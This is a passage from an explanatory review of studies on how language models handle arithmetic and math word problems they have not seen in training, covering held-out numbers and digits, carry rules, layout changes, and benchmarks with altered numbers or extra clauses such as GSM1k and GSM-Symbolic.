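GPT-J-6B's gap by first operand was 16.8 points with smaller numbers and two examples in the prompt. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports similarly high accuracy, from 98.5% to 100%, for four open models on simple additions and subtractions. But model size still matters. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got 22% of Kadlčík and colleagues' additions wrong, so a large gap is possible there.

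The evidence on harder tasks is mixed and less direct. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. It did much better than earlier models on rare variants of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and needed fewer reasoning tokens, when the task or example was likely. The study measures how probable a text is, which is related to, but not the same as, how often its parts occur.

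*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no clear, consistent advantage for frequent numbers in text-embedding models, which represent texts as lists of numbers instead of writing answers. This is only weak evidence against a frequency effect, because the researchers inferred each number's frequency from the size of its internal representation instead of counting occurrences. They also compared the more frequent half of the numbers with the less frequent half, a much weaker contrast than between the top and bottom tenths.

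None of these studies repeats the multiplication test, where GPT-J-6B's gap was largest, on a newer model using frequencies counted in its training text. Researchers could do this for OLMo 2, whose training text is public, but not for a model whose training text is private. Newer models would make errors again on longer numbers, but the frequency comparison would no longer work. Almost no 20-digit number has appeared in training text, so nearly all the counts would be zero, and researchers could not compare a frequent tenth of the numbers with a rare one.

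## Unseen numbers and unseen combinations of familiar numbers

A search of a pretraining corpus can miss a number that appears there in a form the search doesn't cover. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small model from scratch on problems they generate. They then know exactly what the model has seen, and can test it on held-out problems or numbers, meaning ones they deliberately kept out of training.

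A test problem can be unseen because it combines familiar numbers in a new way or because it contains a new number. Consider an addition table covering 0 to 99. If training leaves out 23 + 18 but includes 23 + 7 and 40 + 18, the table is missing one cell, in row 23 and column 18, and the test is a new combination of familiar numbers. If training leaves out every sum with 23 in it, a whole row and a whole column are missing, and 23 itself is new. Sivakumar and Moosavi's five levels put 23 + 18 at the same level, Number and Operation, in both cases, because training includes 40 + 18, which shares a number and an operation with it.

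### Filling in an addition table

A program can fill gaps in an addition table without any instructions for adding, because every row is a mix of the same two basic rows:

row i = i × (1, 1, 1, …, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 2, …, 99)

Mathematicians call such a table a rank-2 matrix, and filling its gaps is matrix completion. Suppose the program has worked out the basic rows from the rest of the table and needs the two weights, a and b, for row 23. If the row contains 23 + 7 = 30 and 23 + 40 = 63, then a + 7b = 30 and a + 40b = 63, so b is 1 and a is 23, and the cell in column 18 is 23 + 18 = 41. If row 23 is empty, there are no equations to solve and any weights will fit, so matrix completion can't fill the row.

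In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave the same random sums of two numbers below 100 to a matrix completion program and to a transformer with 10.6 million parameters and no earlier training. Both became almost perfect at addition in this range once they were given about 1,500 sums, or 15% of all possible sums. This similarity suggested that the transformer might be doing something like matrix completion.

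The researchers then emptied some rows of the matrix by choosing 100, 200 or 500 of the numbers up to 999 at random and keeping them out of the training sums. When answers were written in reverse, with the ones digit first, the model scored 100% on sums with held-out numbers, even with 500 of them missing. With answers in the usual order, it got about 87% of sums right when nothing was held out, and leaving numbers out caused no significant drop. So the model was not just completing a matrix. The result also contrasts with the frequency effect that Razeghi and colleagues found in GPT-J-6B, because here a number could be absent from the training sums without a significant loss of accuracy.

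The likely explanation is that 23 is not entirely new to a model that reads one character at a time, even though row 23 of the table is empty. The model reads 23 as a 2 followed by a 3, and its training data includes many other numbers with a 2 in the tens place or a 3 in the ones place.

### New pairs of familiar numbers

A cleaner test of unseen combinations uses numbers that share no digits. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on the numbers 0 to 58, each a single token. Addition wrapped round after 58, as hours do on a clock, so 40 + 30 gave 11. Some problems used letters, such as b + 19 after a statement that b is 17. The researchers held about 30% of the 59 × 59 pairs out of training in all these forms, and the model got 99.4% of the held-out pairs right.

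They also varied how many pairs the model trained on. After 30,000 training steps, a model needed about a quarter of the 3,481 pairs to answer the rest. This second experiment also helps with a weakness in the first. The researchers don't list 3 + 1 among the forms they removed along with 1 + 3, so the training data may have included the swapped versions of many held-out pairs. If they chose the pairs at random, it would have included them for about 70% of held-out pairs in the first experiment, but for only about 25% when a model trained on a quarter of the pairs. Swapped pairs therefore can't explain most of the success.

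The model represented each number as positions on a set of circles and added two numbers by combining their angles. This method works for any pair of numbers whose positions the model has learned. A number that never occurred in training would presumably have no useful position, so the model's success on unseen combinations of familiar numbers does not imply success on unseen numbers.

Transformers also handled new pairings in a task other than addition. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained them to give one digit of a number written in another base. For example, 414 is 510 in base 9, because it equals 5 × 81 + 1 × 9 + 0. On held-out pairings of a number below 1,000 and a base from 2 to 30, the models averaged 99.83% accuracy. Darade and Thorat note that this rules out recall of the tested pairings but does not prove that the method works without limit.

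The share of the addition table that a model must be trained on depends heavily on the table's size. In *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained image-recognition networks on pictures of sums, holding out each pair in both orders. To get more than 90% of the held-out sums right, the networks needed 86% of the table for numbers up to 29, but only 20% for numbers up to 299. With single digits, the networks failed even when the researchers held out just one pair. In the largest table, 20% is still about 60 sums per row, while a complete row of the single-digit table has ten.

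This may help to explain an odd result in *Too Big to Think*, which trained four transformers on single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out only 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The smallest, with about 1,460 parameters, solved all four held-out problems. The others, with 5,000 to 10.6 million parameters, solved every problem they had trained on but none of the held-out ones. Training the largest model for 50 times as long made no difference. *Too Big to Think* argues that the larger models had enough capacity to memorise the table, so they didn't have to find the rule.

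The argument is plausible for a table of 200 problems, but four held-out problems are a very small test. The study counts 40 because it tested each one ten times. Lee and colleagues' model was as large as the largest of the study's four models, and it learned to add numbers that were not in its training data. It was trained on thousands of different sums, which favors learning a rule over storing each answer.

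### New numbers made of familiar digits

*Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) is an early test of how a model handles numbers missing from training. It trained a modified transformer to add numbers from 0 to 255, each written with eight binary digits. When every number appeared in training, the model got all unseen pairs right. The model also scored 100% on unseen numbers after training on only 89 of the 256, and 96.53% after training on 64, which can form at most a sixteenth of all pairs.

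The model represented each number as the sum of one learned vector for every binary digit that was 1. A held-out number was therefore a new sum of vectors the model had already learned, and the researchers found that the model placed such numbers correctly among the others.

To find out how much depends on the digits, Lee and colleagues kept the digit 5 out of one place at a time in the training data. A model might train on numbers with a 5 in the tens or hundreds place, but never in the ones place. The table compares the results with those from holding out entire numbers. For Lee and colleagues' models, it gives the scores with reversed answers, which were at least 99.9% when nothing was held out.

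| Study | Held out | Still in training | Accuracy on held-out part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 500 of the numbers up to 999 | all ten digits in every place | 100% |
| Yan and colleagues | 192 of 256 numbers | 0 and 1 in every binary place | 96.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 in the tens place | 5 in the other places | 94.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 in the hundreds place | 5 in the other places | 85.5% |
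| Lee and colleagues | 5 in the ones place | 5 in the other places | 66.0% |

Leaving a digit out of one position hurt performance more than leaving out 500 numbers, even though the model had seen that digit in other positions. The effect was largest in the ones place, perhaps because a mistake there can also produce a wrong carry and cause an error in the next column.

Liu and colleagues had found the same boundary in their image networks. Holding out one number caused no errors. Holding out 33 to 37 and 62 to 68 together caused a few, mostly answers that were 10 too low, such as 121 for 66 + 65. Training still included 60, 61 and 69, which have a 6 in the tens place. When they held out a full range such as 60 to 69, accuracy collapsed, even though training still included numbers with a 6 in the ones place.

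### A digit that the model has never had to add

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models on problems that combined two to four single digits with plus and minus signs, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They excluded every problem with 0 as an operand or as the answer. The models still had some practice writing 0, because it could appear at the end of answers such as 10.

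None of the models learned to handle zero, whether they had 800,000 parameters or 124 million, the size of GPT-2. Pretraining on ordinary English text did not change this. The researchers had removed digits and mathematical symbols from most of that text but had also converted many numbers into words, so the models may well have read "zero" without being able to connect it with the symbol.

Including a few zero problems in training made a large difference. With 64 of them among the 10,000 training problems, the model with text pretraining got more than 60% of zero problems right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Text pretraining roughly halved the number of examples needed for a given accuracy.

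The researchers repeated the test with each of the other digits. Digits in the middle of the range were the easiest to handle without practice, and 0, 1 and 9 were the hardest. The researchers distinguished two kinds of error. With 7 held out, a model may fail to write 7 when that is the answer, or it may give a wrong answer to a problem that contains a 7. If it answers 8 to 7 + 2, it is treating the 7 as a 6. The table shows the most common substitution for each kind of error and its share of those errors, based on one training run per digit.

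| Held-out digit | Most common answer in its place | Value it most often had as an operand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (59%) | 4 (41%) |
| 1 | 0 (35%) | 3 (59%) |
| 2 | 3 (71%) | 3 (76%) |
| 3 | 4 (76%) | 4 (70%) |
| 4 | 3 (65%) | 5 (79%) |
| 5 | 6 (52%) | 6 (80%) |
| 6 | 5 (65%) | 5 (79%) |
| 7 | 8 (51%) | 6 (89%) |
| 8 | 9 (69%) | 7 (88%) |
| 9 | 8 (66%) | 6 (53%) |

When the held-out digit was the answer, the model usually missed by one, so it could estimate the size of the result well. When the held-out digit was an operand at either end of the range, the model treated it as a digit nearer the middle, most often treating a 0 as a 4 and a 9 as a 6. It was as if an unfamiliar symbol had the value of an average digit. That would cause a small error for 4 or 5 and a large one for 0 or 9, which fits the pattern of difficulty.

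Two open models with a billion parameters, from the Llama and Pythia families, also failed the zero test. Their pretraining data already included ordinary arithmetic, so the researchers used newly invented tokens for all the digits and signs. The failure means that the models could not work out the value of a new symbol from its absence in a set of otherwise familiar problems, not that they cannot handle an ordinary 0.

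### New values and new lengths

A held-out number between two familiar ones is a much easier test than a number larger than any in training. *A Minimalist Dataset for Systematic Generalization of Perception, Syntax, and Semantics* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces HINT, a benchmark that tests new values separately from new lengths. Its problems are handwritten or typed expressions of single-digit numbers, such as (3 + 2) × 8. Training expressions have at most ten operations, and no intermediate result exceeds 100.

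The five test sets cover familiar expressions in new handwriting, new expressions within both training limits, and expressions that exceed one or both limits. The table gives the accuracy of the best trained model on typed expressions. That model had already seen the problems in the first set during training. GPT-3 was not trained on HINT, and the researchers gave it 100 problems from each set, with and without a request to think step by step.

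| Test set | Operations | Largest value | Best trained model | GPT-3 | GPT-3, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: training expressions | up to 10 | up to 100 | 98.0% | 19% | 42% |
| SS: new expressions | up to 10 | up to 100 | 96.8% | 9% | 36% |
| LS: longer | 11 to 20 | up to 100 | 78.2% | 3% | 5% |
| SL: larger values | up to 10 | 101 to 10,000 | 11.7% | 10% | 49% |
| LL: both | 11 to 20 | 101 to 10,000 | 22.4% | 2% | 6% |

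The trained model was almost as accurate on expressions it had not seen (96.8%) as on those it had (98.0%). Its accuracy fell by about 19 points on longer expressions and almost to zero on those with larger values. The few correct answers in the last two sets came almost entirely from expressions with a large intermediate value but a final answer of 100 or less. A random split of the training expressions would have tested only the second row and made the model appear to have mastered the task.

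GPT-3 had the opposite pattern when it reasoned step by step. It did better on the set with large values than on any other, presumably because large numbers are common in its pretraining text. It did much worse on long expressions. Its scores probably understate its arithmetic ability, because HINT replaces negative results with 0 and rounds division up to a whole number, and the basic prompt did not explain these rules.

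HINT also tests new symbols by fine-tuning its best model on handwritten letters that stand for 11 and 12. When fine-tuning included only the letters and their values, the model averaged 26.5% on expressions that contained them. Someone who knows what 1 + 1 means and learns that x is 11 can work out 1 + x, but the model needed training on calculations that used the new symbols.

### The rule for a single column

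Since digits matter so much, it makes sense to ask which digit rules a model has seen. Column addition takes two digits and a carry from the right, and produces one digit and a carry to the left:

(first digit, second digit, carry in) → (digit out, carry out)

Each column of an addition follows a rule that turns two digits and an incoming carry into a result digit and an outgoing carry. For 23 + 18, the ones column uses (3, 8, 0) → (1, 1), and the tens column uses (2, 1, 1) → (4, 0). Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so 200 rules are enough to add numbers of any length. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, points out that the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 contain all 200.

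Shintani then wrote a program that looks up each column of a test sum among the rules that occur in the training sums. It cannot work out a rule that is missing from them. The table shows how many held-out sums it could solve for each way of choosing them. In the table's last column, the program also treats the two digits in a rule as interchangeable.

| Held-out sums | Observed rules only | Digits interchangeable |
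|---|---|---|
| a random fifth of all sums | 100% | 100% |
| sums with certain pairs of ones digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| sums with certain tens digits and carries | 0% | 70.1% |
| sums in which a carry runs on through the columns | 0% | 0% |
| sums whose swapped version is in training | 9.1% | 100% |

A random 80/20 split of the addition table holds out 2,000 of the 10,000 sums, but even the rarest rules occur in 45 sums, so the training set will almost certainly contain examples of every rule. A model can therefore answer every held-out sum correctly by combining 200 memorized rules. People add on paper the same way, so this hardly counts against the model, but it means the test can't show whether the model could cope with a rule it had not seen.

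The carry-chain split is different because it removes rules from training. In 57 + 68, the tens column adds 5, 6 and a carried 1, and carries again. A two-digit sum needs a rule of this kind only when both columns carry. If the split holds out all such sums, the training data lacks 55 of the 200 rules. The program's score of 0% is therefore due more to missing rules than to any special difficulty of long chains. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes small transformers that trained on random sums of numbers up to 999 and remained generally accurate on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. Their training data probably included all the rules, but not often in that arrangement.

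A real model might also work out a missing rule, which the lookup program can't do. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests this with rows of 0s and 1s that change step by step. A cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are 1. Those three cells have eight possible combinations, and Gray never scored the model's predictions for one of them. Copying the most similar known case would give the wrong answer, because changing any one of the three cells reverses the result.

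In the first 80 training runs, the model recovered the missing rule 8 times. With longer training on the inputs that had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. During training it had to predict four steps in a row, so a wrong guess about the missing rule led to errors in later predictions that did count towards its score. For a related rule, none of ten runs succeeded when the model predicted only one step. This shows that a transformer can learn a rule from its consequences alone. A model might still not recover the missing carries in addition, because holding out every sum that uses them also removes their consequences.

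### The same sums in a new layout

A model trained on every sum in a range can still fail on those sums when the digits change position. Shintani trained a tiny one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with two digits per number and three for the answer, as in 49+07=056. It got 92% of them right. When Shintani added an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%.

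Every padded sum was a problem from training, with the same numbers, operation and digit rules, so all of them would be Exact on Sivakumar and Moosavi's scale. But the model had learned to choose which rule to apply from the digits' positions in the text, and adding a zero changed those positions.

Shintani tried several designs that give a model more information about each digit's place value, but none raised accuracy on the padded sums above 0.1%. Adding the padded sums to the training data raised accuracy on them to 44% but lowered accuracy on the original layout to 59%. A model that gets only about half of its own training problems right has little spare capacity, so this experiment probably exaggerates the problem. It still shows that a model can fail almost completely on test problems whose content exactly matches its training problems.

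The model also had difficulty with real three-digit sums. In two-digit addition, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the tens column carries. After training on both layouts, the model still treated the hundreds digit as a sign of a carry instead of calculating it. Extra copies of familiar sums had no effect on this mistake, but targeted examples reduced it. After several more rounds of targeted examples, a slightly larger model got 82% of the hardest three-digit sums right.

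A layout can also make the rules harder to learn. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer correctly answered only 1% of multiplications of two four-digit numbers after ordinary training, but 89% with a space between the digits. A sum can therefore be new in some respects and familiar in others. Suppose a model has trained on every two-digit sum except 23 + 18, and the test item is 023 + 018. The pair and the layout are new, but both numbers and every digit rule are familiar. If the model fails, calling the item "unseen" does not explain why, and the researcher has to change one of these factors at a time to find the cause.

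### From tiny models to large ones

The successes in these experiments are better evidence about large models than the failures are. If a transformer with 10.6 million parameters can learn to add numbers it has never seen, nothing about transformers prevents it. A failure may only be due to a tiny network or a narrow training set. Large models have seen sums in many layouts, so an extra zero is unlikely to reduce their accuracy from 92% to almost nothing.

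There is direct evidence that larger models also work digit by digit. *Modular Arithmetic* identifies separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, even though Llama 3 reads a number such as 347 as a single token and could in principle treat it as a whole. In one test, the smaller version calculated 347 + 231 = 578. Replacing the activity of its ones-digit neurons with activity from 261 + 512 = 773 changed the answer to 573. Such ones-digit replacements altered only the intended digit in 51% of additions in the smaller version and 24% in the larger one, so these neurons do not account for the whole calculation. The main tests also avoided carries.

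Large models most resemble the small ones in how they handle carries. A model that writes its answer from left to right must choose the first digit of 147 + 255 before it has written the others. The tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the ones column carries. It does, which makes the sum 402. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), language models look only one digit ahead when they add, so they may start with a 3 instead of a 4. Every digit rule in this sum is familiar, so the mistake comes from the order in which the model needs the results.

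Bie and colleagues provide a way to tell a missing rule from an unreliable one. They found that mistakes on close carries, where a column adds up to 9 or 10, largely fit a model in which each close carry has the same independent chance p of going wrong. With n close carries, the chance of getting them all right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of a mistake on each close carry, is 2%, a model has a 67% chance of getting through a sum with 20 close carries without such a mistake. A model that lacked a rule would fail on every sum that needed it, whatever the length. The commercial models of 2025 behaved more as if they had the rule and applied it with a small error rate, so they could get long sums wrong even when they had learned everything those sums required.

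## Overlap in operations, wording and solution steps

A model that can multiply 23 by 18 still has to recognise when a question calls for multiplication. Word problems seldom name the operation, so a model may have "seen" it in training in several senses:

- the symbol, as in 23 × 18
- a word or phrase for it, such as "times" or "twice as many"
- the template, such as a story about rows of seats with blanks for the numbers
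- the order of steps, such as adding two numbers and then multiplying the sum by a third

Sivakumar and Moosavi's five levels ignore the wording, and these four questions show how much that leaves out.

| Question | Expression | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Britney has 23 knitting needles and buys another 18. How many does she have? | 23 + 18 | 41 |
| A club of 23 people increases its membership by 18. How many members does it have? | 23 + 18 | 41 |
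| Maya has 23 marbles. Tom has 18 more than Maya. How many does Tom have? | 23 + 18 | 41 |
| Maya has 23 marbles. Maya has 18 more than Tom. How many does Tom have? | 23 − 18 | 5 |

The needles and club questions have the same expression but share almost no words. The two marble questions use exactly the same words in a different order, but one needs addition and the other needs subtraction. A model that learned to add whenever it read "more" would get one of them right and the other wrong.

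### More questions or more templates

Sivakumar and Moosavi fine-tuned FLAN-base on three sets of questions to test whether unfamiliar wording was limiting their models' performance. The first set was the original 200,000 questions from the teachers' templates. The second added 100,000 questions from the same templates. The third instead added 100,000 questions from 226 new templates, taken from GSM8K and from AQUA, a collection of algebra word problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. The whole-test figures are derived from the published results for the 19 versions of the test.

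| Test items | Original 200,000 | 100,000 more, same templates | 100,000 more, with new templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | 17.7 | 16.9 | 27.4 |
| Original problems | 26.6 | 24.5 | 39.9 |
| Random two-digit numbers | 21.9 | 22.1 | 33.1 |
| Numbers written as words | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Addition, as published | 30.2 | 23.9 | 64.9 |

Training on more questions from the same templates did not improve the model's accuracy, although they added 100,000 calculations. New templates raised accuracy on the whole test by about ten points, but they did not help with unfamiliar text in which the numbers were written as words.

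The two scores behind the most striking result, the jump in addition from 30.2% to 64.9%, are probably not comparable. The scores by operation for the model with new templates all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers in a single version of the test, which has 1,111 problems. These add up to 404, that model's total on the version with numbers in the thousands. The other two models' scores by operation match averages over all the versions. The gain in addition may still be large, but these figures can't show how large.

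It is also unclear how much of the gain came from wording. Of the 100,000 added questions, 45,000 used nine patterns of operations that the original set lacked, such as (a × b) + c. None of the nine is in the test, so these questions didn't train the model on the test's patterns. But a model trained on only a few patterns can do fairly well by guessing which one applies, and a wider range may make it rely more on the details of the question.

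Sivakumar and Moosavi lean towards the mathematical explanation, because the relative gain was about 187% on problems with two operations and 95% on problems with one. That argument depends on the mismatched scores, and relative gains look large when the starting accuracy is only 5% or 8%. A cleaner experiment would add new templates that use only the old patterns.

### Keeping the steps and changing the numbers

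Other researchers change the test instead of the training data, much as Dalton did by rewriting sums. They give a model new versions of published problems that take the same steps to solve.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, went further and replaced the problems entirely. They had people write new ones in the style of GSM8K, without help from a language model, and kept 1,205 that resembled the originals in number of steps and size of answer. This new set is called GSM1k. People who saw one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In timed tests, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so GSM1k was apparently no harder.

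Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the pattern was clearest in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K text tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But Zhang and colleagues found that even these models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% and still solved over half of GSM1k. Since the numbers, stories and wording all changed together, the comparison can't show which of them the models had relied on.

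In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran a narrower test that kept each problem's story. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra clauses. Results for four of the 25 models they tested, in percent, were as follows.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
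|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Accuracy stayed close to that on the original problems when only the names changed, but fell further when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the declines as a sign of possible contamination, and hypothesised that the models were reproducing reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

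Ivanova and colleagues, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), objected that the significance test used for the smaller declines treated the score on the 100 original questions as fixed, when that score is also subject to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the alternative test, but they reject its assumptions. In their view, a solver who has understood a school problem should get every version right, so variation between versions is itself evidence of poor understanding. This standard is demanding, since people who understand a problem also make mistakes, though Mirzadeh and colleagues think this happens very rarely.

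*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* reran 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for Python code instead of a written calculation. The study also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. It measured the load of numbers in a question as

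γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

where the sum runs over every whole number written in digits. A question with 23 and 18 scores 2.6, and one with 230 and 180 scores 4.6. Allowing for γ removed the significance in half of the remaining cases.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely to account for much. They extracted the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. This small difference per equation grows over a whole solution. If a problem takes four equations, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic errors alone could therefore explain more than two of the eight points that this model lost.

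### Changed numbers in 2026

The models in those studies are now old. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tested three newer open models, though not the strongest available, and kept the new numbers small. One GSM8K problem is about Natalia, who sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Their program changes it in these steps:

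1. A language model writes the calculation as an expression, 48 + 48 ÷ 2, and the program checks that it gives the published answer, 72.
2. The language model marks which numbers can change, and proposes 30 for 48 and 5 for 2.
3. The program recalculates the answer, 30 + 30 ÷ 5 = 36.
4. The language model lists the phrases to replace, and the program edits only those, so that "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many".
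5. Automatic checks discard versions in which the text and the new answer may disagree.

Barker and colleagues started from problems that GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model, had answered correctly. They did the same for MAWPS and MultiArith, two older collections of mostly shorter problems. The table compares each model's accuracy on all the original problems with its accuracy on the changed ones.

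| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, changed | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, changed | MultiArith, original | MultiArith, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100% |

The paper reports larger drops on GSM8K of 25.8 points for Gemma 4, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.2 for GPT-OSS. It measures them from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved every original problem. Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1 had not solved them all, so 100% is too high a baseline for those two models. Their full-set scores are probably too low a baseline, because problems that GPT-OSS can solve tend to be easier for other models too. Gemma 4's true drop is therefore probably between 7 and 26 points, and DeepSeek-R1's between 2 and 19.

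Even for GPT-OSS, the 12.2-point drop may overstate the effect of changing the problems. A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so testing only problems it solved before will produce some decline even if the problems stay the same. Running GPT-OSS again on the unchanged problems would show how large that decline is.

Changing the numbers hardly affected accuracy on MAWPS and MultiArith, although models have had plenty of opportunity to memorise these collections, which have been public for about as long as GSM8K or longer. Editing errors may partly explain the drop in accuracy on GSM8K. The checks rejected 61% of the edited GSM8K questions, compared with 6% for MAWPS and 4% for MultiArith, because the same quantity often appears twice in GSM8K's longer stories. Some faulty questions probably passed the checks, and each would count as a mistake by the model.

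A drop after a change of numbers is what one would expect if a model had memorised the originals. Several other causes would produce it too, and most can be checked:

- **Harder arithmetic:** the new numbers may be longer or need more carrying. Giving the model the bare calculation, without the story, would reveal this.
- **Rarer numbers:** the new numbers may be less common in training text even if they are no longer.
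- **Altered phrases:** "a fifth as many" is a less usual phrase than "half as many", so the wording has changed as well.
- **Faulty questions:** if several models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong.
- **Unfinished or unreadable answers:** a program that looks for the last number in a response can miss a correct answer.

### An extra clause

The last column of the *GSM-Symbolic* table comes from a test of whether familiar phrases trigger familiar operations. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that similar sentences in the training data usually called for subtraction. They also found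 models treating any mention of a discount as a reason to multiply.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new clauses, and scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked the clauses and judged only 117 to be irrelevant. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which changes the points total. On the remaining 117, accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

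That is good evidence that many of the apparent failures were reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. The filter may also make the models look somewhat better than they are, because if one language model easily recognises a clause as irrelevant, others will probably ignore it. The kiwi question seems clear enough, and the older models got it wrong.

Adding a relevant clause to a problem changes the solution steps. In another *GSM-Symbolic* problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. One longer version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes, and a second also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one added clause and to 44.8% with two.

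Some decline in accuracy is expected as solutions get longer. If every added clause carried the same risk, each would multiply accuracy by the same factor. For Phi-3.5-mini, the factor was 0.79 for the first extra clause and 0.69 for the second. Mirzadeh and colleagues see such accelerating losses as consistent with pattern matching. But clauses also differ in difficulty. A discount that applies only above a threshold is harder than another price cut, and one clause can add more than one step. The strongest model, o1-preview, showed no decline.

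### Longer, combined and unfamiliar methods

Generating problems gives researchers more control over the solution steps. *MathGAP* (2024) builds word problems from proof trees, which show how each intermediate result follows from facts or earlier results. Researchers can show a model shallow problems as examples and then test it on deeper ones, where depth is the length of the longest chain of inferences. Accuracy fell as the trees became deeper and wider, especially when a step combined several results that also had to be worked out. Reordering the sentences also affected the models, although it leaves the proof unchanged.

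Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separate three ways in which a solution can go beyond the training problems.

| Type | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a harder case | count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | do the same for a 12-sided figure |
| Compositional: two methods together | find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
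| Transformative: a new method | solve −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0 | solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0 |

The transformative example shows why the operations in a problem are a poor guide to how familiar it is. Both equations use only powers, multiplication, addition and subtraction. The training equation can be solved by the standard method of trying whole numbers and simple fractions until one works, and x = 5 does. The test equation has no such solution. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is easy to solve as a quadratic equation in t⁵. A solver who has only practised the standard method has to think of the substitution.

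Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems for each test. The trained model often did well on harder problems of the same kind. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the difficulty used in training and reached 83% on harder puzzles. On greatest common divisor problems, however, accuracy at the hardest level stayed at 3%, even when training included every level below it. Difficulty in that task depends on the size of the answer, so the model may have used the right method but made mistakes in the longer arithmetic.

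Training helped less when problems required combining methods. Practice with rotated polygons raised accuracy on that skill from 13% to 69%, but accuracy on problems that needed two separately practised skills usually rose by less than six points. Some closely related pairs of skills gained 7.5 to 15 points. On transformative problems, accuracy was often zero after training. On matrix rank problems of this type, it fell from 70% to 40%, apparently because practice had reinforced a method that the test problems were designed to make ineffective.

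These results come from a small model trained on 1,000 problems, and a larger model with broader training may do much better. The researchers also controlled only the reinforcement learning data and did not check whether the pretraining data contained the clever substitution, so even a success would not have proved that the model invented the method.

### Familiar symbols with new rules

*MatheMagic* (2025) generates questions in which digits or operators have altered meanings, and either states the new rule or gives examples from which the model has to infer it. For example, if + means multiplication, 23 + 18 is 414, and a model that answers 41 has applied the usual meaning of +.

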